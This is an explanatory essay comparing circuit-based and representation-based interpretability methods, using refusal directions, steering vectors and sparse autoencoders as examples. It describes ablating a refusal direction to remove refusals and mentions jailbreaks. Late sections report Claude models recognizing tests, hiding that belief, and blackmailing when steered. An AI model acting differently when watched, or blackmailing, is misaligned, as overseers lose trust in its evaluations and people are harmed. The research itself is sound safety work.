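# Do circuit analysis and representation-level methods find the same features in language models?

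## The two approaches and what it means for them to agree

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions. Nobody writes down what those numbers compute, and the field of interpretability tries to work it out.

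*Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two views of how to explain a model, which it calls complementary. The bottom-up view explains a model through the functions of its components and the circuits they form. The top-down view explains a behavior, such as dishonesty, by analyzing the model's internal representations. The two could be complementary because they describe the same internal objects, in which case each can check the other, or because they describe different objects, in which case a result from one has little bearing on results from the other.

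Papers define "top-down" differently. *UniCog* (2026) follows the common usage, which covers any method that begins with observable behavior and looks for an explanation in representations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reserves the term for methods that begin with a list of algorithms the model might be running, and it cites work on refusal, a standard top-down example elsewhere, as bottom-up. The common usage is more helpful here because it sorts methods by where they start, and their end products can look alike. For example, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compared two vectors, both lists of numbers to add to a model's internal state. One was built from a few causally important attention heads and the other from contrasts in overall activity.

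### Inside a model that declines a request

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model replied that it could not create content that defames anyone. A request for the health benefits of yoga normally gets a list of benefits. Something inside the model differs between the two requests before the first word of the reply appears.

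The model first turns each token into a list of d numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, d is 2,304. Each layer then adds to this list, so that after any layer

stream = starting values + everything the attention heads have added + everything the MLPs have added.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms each token's activation separately. An attention head moves information between tokens. Its attention scores, which come from the "query" and "key" parts of the head, set how much each earlier token contributes, and its value path sets what the head copies from those tokens into the stream.

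This division of labor matters for refusal because the model begins its reply from the last token before the reply, while the words "defamatory" and "heroin" sit several tokens earlier. Only attention heads can carry information from those tokens to the last one. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a score for every possible next token. In a refusal, the first token of "I cannot" scores higher than the first token of a headline.

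An activation is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and many researchers suppose that it is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each f is the unit-length direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. One f might stand for "this request is harmful", another for "the text is in French". This is the linear representation hypothesis, and researchers dispute how far it holds. On this view, a feature is a property that the model both represents and uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the structure to predict the concept, and also requires that changing the structure changes behavior connected with the concept.

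### Tools that start from the behavior

To build a probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred requests, saves the activation h at one layer and token position for each, and labels it by whether the model went on to refuse. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset, and converts the result into a probability of refusal. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The trained w is a direction in activation space.

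High accuracy on new requests shows that information about refusal is present in the activation. Later layers may still ignore that information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies refusal. Accuracy on the training requests shows even less, because a linear probe can usually separate any labeling when there are more dimensions than examples. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models acknowledge hints that influenced their answers, probes separated the training data perfectly in every setting, with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions and roughly 260 to 1,100 examples. On held-out items from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they did only modestly better than chance. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with the original's.

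A difference-in-means direction needs no training. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts between request and reply, which gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. They then tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and best produced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. The published direction therefore reflects its effect on behavior as well as the difference between the two sets of activations.

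A steering vector is any vector v that a researcher adds to activations to change behavior:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The term names a use and not a recipe: v may be a difference in means, the weights of a probe, an entry from a learned dictionary, or the result of a direct search for a vector that makes certain outputs likely. The opposite operation is ablation. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

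new h = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi and colleagues added their vector only at the layer it came from, but ablated it at every layer and every token so that no later component could write it back. Adding the vector therefore tests whether an intervention at one layer is enough to produce refusal, while ablating it tests whether the model still refuses when the direction is removed everywhere.

### Tools that start from the parts

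Activation patching asks which components matter by swapping their outputs between two runs. For the running example, a researcher might pair the defamation request with a harmless twin of the same length, say a request for an article about a president's love of gardening. The model processes the twin first, and the researcher saves every activation. Then the model processes the harmful request again, except that one attention head's output at one token now takes its saved value from the twin. The effect of that head is

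effect = refusal score in the normal run − refusal score in the patched run.

The refusal score could be the difference between the model's scores for "I cannot" and for a compliant opening. If patching a head causes a large drop in the refusal score, the head was carrying something that refusal depends on. The researcher repeats this for each head and MLP, and can also patch a single connection between two components.

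A large model has too many connections to test each one this way, so attribution estimates all the effects together. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in value between the two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the refusal score changes as that value changes. This takes only two forward runs and one backward pass. The estimate treats the model as linear near the current input, so it can miss effects that appear only when several parts change at once.

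A circuit is the set of components and connections that remain after such tests have removed the unimportant ones. One procedure starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, drops those whose effect falls below a chosen threshold, and then follows the remaining connections further back. Another keeps the connections with the highest attribution scores. Both produce a wiring diagram, which for refusal might show one head that copies information from "defamatory" to the end of the prompt, an MLP that transforms this information, and a later head that responds to the result.

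The researcher then tests the diagram by measuring its faithfulness, which is the share of the refusal behavior that survives when everything outside the circuit is held at a baseline value. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, since models often have redundant routes to the same output. A circuit also depends on the prompts, baseline and threshold used to find it. Two careful teams could therefore draw somewhat different circuits for refusal in the same model, so an apparent disagreement between a circuit and a direction may come from these choices.

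### Where sparse autoencoders stand

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with neither a behavior nor a component. Researchers collect activations from a large body of text and train a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

rebuilt h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Training penalizes the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the z values. The second penalty keeps the list sparse. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with a direction d and, on any given input, a strength z. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is strongest and writes a description of it. These descriptions can mislead. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024)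 gives the example of a latent labeled "references to coffee" that sometimes tracks beans, so turning it up produces talk of coffee only some of the time.

Researchers usually class SAEs as bottom-up because circuits can be built from the features they learn. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuit analysis as a method that treats learned features as its fundamental units. The nodes in such a circuit are SAE latents, or similar features, rather than whole attention heads and MLPs.

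A latent taken alone is only a direction, which is also what a probe or a difference in means produces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) both object that the dictionaries that latents come from decompose activations, which are the result of a network's mechanisms, rather than the mechanisms themselves. Both papers promote a rival approach that decomposes the model's weights, but the objection does not depend on whether that approach succeeds. We can know that a "harmful request" latent is active without knowing which heads produced it or which later parts of the model respond to it.

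In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) also give direct evidence that geometry is an incomplete guide to computation. They trained SAEs around a single layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and looked for cases where a latent already in the stream and a latent in the MLP's output jointly predict a latent in the stream after the layer. Then they ablated the MLP latent and checked whether the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. It did for 38,125 of 262,735 candidates. A search for directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 would have missed 88% of these strong causal links, because neither source latent was that similar to the latent they helped to produce. It would have missed 54% of those found in the larger Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates.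 A looser search did better in Gemma, where the 30,000 candidates with the highest cosine similarity between the MLP latent and the predicted latent included 68% of the strong links.

Which SAE latent a probe matches, and how well, depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contain latents missing from smaller ones, and that a latent's direction can often be broken down further. If a refusal probe lines up with a refusal latent, the two methods have found similar directions, but establishing a match with a circuit also requires tracing what writes that latent and what reads it.

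### Four kinds of agreement

"The two methods agree" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Two methods find the *same direction* when their vectors at the same layer have a high cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues measured this similarity between the edits that several methods make to steer a model toward simple topics such as yoga or coffee. Probes and steering vectors gave similar directions, which the researchers attribute to the data the two methods shared. SAE edits were somewhat similar to both. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final output. Edits based on it were nearly perpendicular to those from the other three methods, even when every method succeeded in changing the text.

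*Same parts* means that two methods pick out the same heads, MLPs, latents or connections. A direction does not come with a list of parts, but a researcher can work out which parts write it because the residual stream is a sum. The amount of a direction r in an activation is the sum of the amounts that each component wrote. A researcher can therefore rank heads and MLPs by how much of the refusal direction they write and compare the ranking with a refusal circuit. The ranking leaves out the parts that respond to the direction, which have to be found by patching.

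*Same effect under intervention* means that acting on what each method found changes the model's behavior in the same way, including side effects. Identical vectors added at the same place with the same strength must have identical effects, but vectors with similar effects need not be similar. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors found by direct optimization in three models. The cosine between the two kinds of vector never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value, yet their behavioral results were comparable. Steering had a measurable effect only in Gemma 3 12B, so the comparable results in the other two models are uninformative. Gemma 3 12B alone is still enough to show that similar behavior does not require a shared direction. Barez and colleagues make a related point about refusal, that a direction can steer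 the model successfully without being the only structure behind the behavior, or a complete one.

*Same predictions on new cases* means that both methods correctly predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to build them. A refusal direction predicts that the model will refuse a request if the activation lies far enough along that direction. A circuit gives a different kind of prediction, for example that the model will fail to refuse a reworded request because one crucial head does not respond to the new wording. Whether predictions agree depends heavily on the choice of test cases. A direction for "harmful" and a direction for "about to refuse" give the same predictions on ordinary requests, where harm and refusal go together, but different predictions on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

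### How large a cosine counts as a match

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along axis one, the cosine between them is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same derivation for 384 dimensions and gets 0.051. For Gemma 2 2B, with d = 2,304, the typical size is 1/48, or about 0.02.

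A cosine of 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B is more than 14 times the typical chance value, but it is still a poor match, because only 9% of one vector's squared length (the cosine squared) lies along the other. Papers that report only that a cosine is far above chance have not established that the two vectors point in the same direction.

Searching for the best match raises the cosine expected by chance. The highest cosine between one random direction and a dictionary of 16,000 random latents in 2,304 dimensions will be about 0.08. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) also found that pairs of trained latents are slightly more likely to have high cosines than pairs of random vectors. A safer baseline than 1/√d is therefore the cosine between the vector of interest and vectors for unrelated concepts from the same layer of the same model.

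### When a contrast recovers one feature

If an activation really is a weighted sum of feature directions, simple algebra shows what a difference in means contains. Averaging over the harmful requests leaves each direction f in place and replaces its strength by its average strength. The same holds for the harmless requests. Subtracting one average from the other gives

r = Δ₁f₁ + Δ₂f₂ + Δ₃f₃ + …

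where each Δ is the change in a feature's average strength between the two sets. Nothing in the subtraction singles out refusal. Every feature whose average differs enters the result, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose only two features change and their directions are perpendicular. Refusal is stronger by 2 on the harmful requests, and harmful content by 1.5. Then r = 2 × refusal + 1.5 × harmful content. Its length is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so its cosine is 2/2.5 = 0.8 with the refusal feature and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 with the harmful-content feature. The vector r is therefore a mixture of two features, even though its cosine with the refusal feature is nearly forty times the chance level in Gemma 2 2B.

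The mixture affects both reading and control. The table shows three kinds of request, and a feature's strength is zero when that feature is absent.

| Request | Refusal, harmful content | Reading along r̂ | Refusal, harmful content after ablating r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 2, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| Harmful, answered | 0, 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.72, 0.96 |
| Harmless, refused | 2, 0 | 1.6 | 0.72, −0.96 |

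On the typical harmful request, ablation completely removes both the refusal feature and the harmful-content feature, so it looks like a perfect intervention. On the harmless request that the model refuses, it leaves about a third of the refusal feature and pushes the harmful-content feature below zero. The reading is also positive for a harmful request that the model answers. Someone who tested only ordinary harmful and harmless requests would miss these last two results.

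In the ideal case described in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the two members of every contrast pair differ by the same constant vector, and the mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly. Even then, the vector is a single feature only if the pairs differ in a single feature. Balanced designs can help isolate one. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studies prompts built from three elements and writes each activation as an overall mean plus a term for each element and each combination of elements. Averaging over all prompts that share a given relation between two elements cancels the terms for single elements.

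Unrelated differences rarely cancel so neatly in natural data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a plain difference of means can also encode topic, writing style or length, and that imbalances can remain even after deliberate balancing. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, looked for such mixtures directly. They matched activations from very unsafe responses with their nearest neighbors from safe ones and trained a small SAE on the differences. The "unsafe" vector contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behavior in a targeted way.

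*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that when feature directions are not perpendicular, a change along one also changes the other feature. This overlap also distorts the cosine. If refusal and harmful content had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the same changes of 2 along refusal and 1.5 along harmful content would give a vector with a cosine of 0.90 with refusal. The match would look better even though the vector combined the two features in the same proportions as before.

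For refusal, the obvious remedy is to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. If the two groups are equally harmful on average, the harmfulness term drops out. But Arditi and colleagues found that chat models refused nearly all of the plainly harmful requests in their tests, so the answered group has to come from borderline requests or from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. These prompts differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and each difference adds a new term to the sum.

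## Three views on whether the two approaches find the same features

Researchers disagree about how closely a circuit and a direction should match. Some expect both methods to find the same features, because they think a model stores each concept as a direction that any sound method will find. Others think circuits and directions describe a model at different levels, much as air can be described by its molecules or by weather fronts. A third group doubts that a model has one true list of features, and trusts only interventions and predictions on new cases.

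### The same features, because concepts are directions

The argument for expecting the two approaches to find the same features rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, divided it into two claims in a July 2024 research update, and Hewitt (2026) quotes both to dispute them in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Olah calls one composition as addition: "The presence of a feature is represented by adding that feature." Under this claim, the activation for feedback in an informal style would be the sum of a feedback vector and an informal-style vector. The other, intensity as scaling, is that a feature's strength, or the model's confidence that it is present, determines the length of the vector that the model adds. A text that is probably about Monday would get a shorter Monday vector than one that names the day.

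Suppose both claims hold for refusal, and only two attention heads write the refusal feature f. On harmful requests one head adds 1.2f and the other adds 0.8f, and on harmless requests they add nothing. If the two sets of requests differ in no other feature, the difference between their average activations is 2f. Patching finds the two heads, because replacing their outputs with those from harmless requests removes 2f from the residual stream, along with any effect it had on later components. The contrast and patching therefore lead to the same vector. An SAE trained at that layer should also learn a latent close to f, since the sparsity penalty favors representing a recurring vector with one latent rather than several.

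Much evidence fits this picture. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), experiments overwhelmingly support the hypothesis, including by finding compact directions that encode abstract concepts and also affect the model's output. If a concept is a direction, every pair of examples with and without it should differ by roughly the same vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better on datasets where these differences point the same way, and on datasets where the two groups of activations lie further apart. It also found that steering was unreliable for behaviors without a coherent direction.

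The hypothesis may therefore be true of some concepts and false of others. Hewitt credits a 2024 essay by Smith with separating a strong version, which says every feature is a direction, from a weak version, which says some are. Someone who expects circuits and directions to agree about refusal needs only the weak version to be true, as long as refusal is one of the features that are directions.

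Zhao and colleagues add a practical reason to combine the approaches. Large models are too complicated to analyze component by component, so much of the theory of circuits comes from small artificial models. The behaviors that matter for alignment, such as dishonesty, appear in large models, where researchers can study them with representation-level methods. If both approaches describe the same directions, researchers can use results from one in the other. For example, they can start from an honesty direction and trace the circuit that produces it. Zhao and colleagues survey the two literatures but do not test whether this works, and their claim that the approaches are complementary is also compatible with the second view.

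The best objection to the same-features view is that, although concepts are directions, different methods need not recover the same direction for a given concept. A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model uses nearly perpendicular directions that interfere somewhat with each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a small example in which a model must represent three independent concepts in two dimensions, so at least one pair of directions cannot be perpendicular.

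Interference makes the direction a model writes for a feature differ from the direction it reads. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0) and harmful content along (0.5, 0.87), which gives them a cosine of 0.5. A later component that should respond to refusal and ignore harmful content has to read along (0.87, −0.5), which is perpendicular to harmful content and has a cosine of 0.87 with refusal. If it read along (1, 0), it would also pick up harmful content at half strength. A clean contrast recovers the direction the heads write. An analysis of the later component's weights recovers the direction it reads, and so may a probe trained on examples where refusal and harm vary separately. These different vectors all correctly describe the same feature.

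In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether the two approaches agree. If steering vectors encode concepts, an SAE should break them down into latents that include the one for the vector's concept more often than chance. Shukla tested 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using four methods of making steering vectors at five layers. The concept's latent appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after correction for multiple tests.

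This is strong evidence that simply running steering vectors through an SAE does not translate them into latents. It is weaker evidence against shared features, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct whole activations, while a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. In a standard SAE, the strengths z cannot be negative, so the SAE cannot directly represent a vector turning a feature down. The test also requires a correctly labeled latent for each concept, and labels can be misleading.

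A reader of the forum post *SAE vs. RepE* noticed a different sign of imperfect separation in an Anthropic study. The study examined how a model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. To make the model answer for China instead of Texas, the researchers multiplied the strengths of the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the Texas features had captured everything the model represented about Texas, setting them to zero should have been enough. The change did redirect the model, so the features were clearly related to the right concept, but the odd multipliers suggest that the features captured only part of it or were mixed with something else.

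### Different objects at different levels

*Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, turned the top-down approach into a research program. The researcher starts with a concept such as honesty and writes prompts that bring it out to different degrees. The researcher then records the model's activations, takes the differences in activations between pairs of prompts, and finds the main axis along which those differences vary. This axis can be used to read the concept from new activations and to control the model. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the axis much as neuroscientists test a brain region, by checking whether activity along it tracks the behavior, whether stimulating it produces the behavior, and whether suppressing it removes the behavior.

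Zou and colleagues took their framing from neuroscience. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thought by tracing specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by describing the joint activity of a whole population of neurons as a point moving through a space. On this view, many different wirings could produce the same movement. Zou and colleagues placed circuit research on the Sherringtonian side and their own program on the Hopfieldian side.

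If that parallel holds, asking whether a circuit and a direction are the same feature may be a category mistake. A circuit is a set of connected parts, and a direction is a property of the state those parts produce together. Two models could have similar honesty directions but compute them with entirely different attention heads.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that the lower level is the wrong place to look. Hendrycks also co-authored *Representation Engineering*. They start from the view that language models are complex systems, in which enormous numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behavior that no single part displays. Meteorologists do not forecast by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution.

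Their main argument concerns compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation is therefore likely to leave out details that matter, many of them about unusual cases for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Safety failures often occur in those cases.

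Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with examples of disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on another dataset the same neuron responded to quite different sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding components that handled one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behavior after researchers delete entire layers. They take this to show that studying single components reveals little compared with studying how the components are organized.

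The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that an account of a large model can be both complete and readable. It does not favor directions over circuits, because a direction compresses the model much more. If omitting edge cases makes an explanation suspect, steering vectors should be among the most suspect. In Gemma 2 2B, a refusal direction has 2,304 numbers, while the model has more than two billion, and the direction has no terms for special cases. In the first section's worked example, a direction that completely removed refusal on typical harmful requests left a third of it in place on harmless requests that the model refused.

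The comparison with weather also allows more cross-checks than the argument suggests. Physicists can treat temperature as a quantity in its own right, but it depends on how fast molecules move, so if a measurement of the molecules implied a different temperature, someone must have made a mistake. Directions depend on parts in a similar way, since heads and MLPs jointly write them into the residual stream. So even if circuits and directions are two levels, they should still agree in the sense that the parts in the circuit add up to the direction, though no single part may resemble it.

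Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), also rejects the search for extracted features, but in favor of studying the network's own neurons and circuits. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who worked on the early circuits papers, contrasts this approach with one that assumes a list of features and trains a second model, such as an SAE, to extract them. Researchers adopted the second approach because neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

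Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata and Olah reported in 2019. In that circuit, the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions with less room learned coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

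Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some apparent mixtures are concepts that grew during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

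Cammarata says these percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes. But other tests support the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, which would reconcile legible neurons with the evidence for overlapping directions. Every layer communicates through the stream, so compression is most needed there. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference. For example, suppose 100 features are active at strength 1 along random directions in Gemma 2 2B. Each adds about 0.02, the typical chance cosine,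 to the reading along an unrelated direction, with a random sign, so together they add about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. A component can filter out noise of that size with a threshold, but noise that built up again at every step of a computation would be much harder to handle.

If Linsefors is right, the second view can be stated more exactly than the weather analogy allows. The model would compute with neurons and use directions to encode the results it passes along. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its current activation, to the residual stream, so a researcher could list the neurons whose vectors add up to the refusal direction and check whether their functions relate to refusal. Neurons with clear, relevant functions would connect the two levels. If the list were long and the neurons had clear functions unrelated to refusal, the direction would be only a statistical summary, useful for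 controlling the model but not a step in its computation.

### Features that depend on the method

The third view starts from the flexibility of the tools. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, has raised objections to both families of methods. He helped develop a leading causal method and AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs steered models worse than simple baselines did.

Potts argues against SAEs on the grounds that their two goals, rebuilding activations faithfully and producing readable latents, conflict. An SAE with a large dictionary and no sparsity penalty could rebuild activations almost perfectly but would explain nothing. Increasing the penalty makes the latents more readable but the reconstruction less faithful. Sparsity also does not determine which latents are correct, because different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. When a concept is missing from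 the dictionary, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks it too.

Researchers' expectations can also influence a method that supposedly needs no labels. A researcher may adjust the setup and retrain until the expected latents appear, or choose training text that makes them likely. If an SAE latent then matches a refusal probe, the researcher may have influenced the match twice, by deciding what counts as refusal for the probe and by deciding when the SAE was good enough to keep.

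Potts's objections to causal methods concern distributed alignment search, which looks for one or a few directions that carry one step of a hypothesized calculation. Suppose a researcher thinks a model solves 2 × (3 + 5) by first computing the sum in brackets and storing it somewhere. They run the model on 3 × (2 + 1) and copy part of the activation from that run into the run on 2 × (3 + 5). If that part stores the sum, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6 instead of 16. The search adjusts which directions to copy until as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer.

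This looks like much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher has changed the model's answer in a specific way, but the search can sometimes find directions that work even in a network with random weights. It can try every layer and token, and activations have a very large number of dimensions. The swapped activation may also be one that no real prompt would produce, and the method needs carefully matched pairs of problems, which can favor the hypothesis that suggested them. Potts's preferred safeguard is to test whether the directions still work on new cases, where directions found in random networks generally fail. This test is impossible if the search has already used every relevant example.

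Hewitt's experiments give a concrete example of the same worry for steering. In the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one vector v that steers a common language model toward four different tasks, depending only on the strength α at which it is added. One task is to write responses with negative sentiment. The optimization made the desired responses more likely, while a penalty limited other changes to the model's predictions. Adding α₁v steers the model toward the first task alone, adding α₂v toward the second alone, and so on. Under the intensity-as-scaling claim, a larger α should have produced more of the same concept.

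In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each of which steers the model well toward its own task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, selectively steers the model toward a third, unrelated task, whereas composition as addition implies that it should combine the first two behaviors.

A few neurons are enough to show how a model could respond in this way. Take neurons that output zero until their input crosses a threshold and then rise in proportion to it, and let x be the amount of v in the stream. The combination

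max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 4. Any later part that depends on this combination responds to v at strength 2 and ignores it at strength 4, and three more neurons with higher thresholds could do the reverse. Sums can have their own effects too. If x and y are the amounts of two vectors, a neuron that outputs max(0, x + y − 1.5) stays at zero when either vector is present alone at strength 1, and becomes active when both are. A real MLP has thousands of neurons that gradient descent can combine in such ways.

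A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because an optimizer built them to have these effects, whereas a difference in means comes from activations on real text. Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it on the grounds that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and that vectors from gradient descent generally steer better and damage the quality of the text less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really be linear.

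The objection still has some force. A penalty on changes in a model's predictions does not by itself keep its activations within the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's response to activations outside that range may reveal little about its normal computation. One candidate definition would count a direction as natural only if real inputs vary along it, and would test it only at strengths that real inputs reach. Experiments could determine whether Hewitt's vectors would fail that test. The existing experiments already show that we cannot infer "v is the model's feature for B" from "adding v produces behavior B", since by that reasoning Hewitt's single direction would be the feature for four unrelated behaviors.

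### Two laboratories judge methods by results

Some large interpretability teams have moved in a similar direction for practical reasons. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It also tries simple methods before complicated ones.

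The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 on them, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but came to think it could not tell what a better score meant. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that probes built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they generally did not. It now regards SAEs as powerful tools for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose, which is how top-down work usually starts.

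The team's leading example comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior in 0% of runs on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of investment in them.

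The DeepMind team points out that the vector could have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case it would have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. It also reports that several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike the chosen vector, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Vectors that are equally effective at suppressing these mentions can therefore have different effects on the behavior being tested. Explaining the difference would require learning what each vector contains or which parts of the model respond to it, and the pragmatic approach treats this kind of understanding as optional.

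Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift a year later. The team had focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so relying on reading their outputs is riskier. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what the model was "thinking" at the time.

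Some of Anthropic's newer tools produce neither directions nor circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Cosine similarity cannot be computed between a sentence and a refusal direction, so the two methods can only be compared by checking whether they make the same predictions and whether other evidence supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

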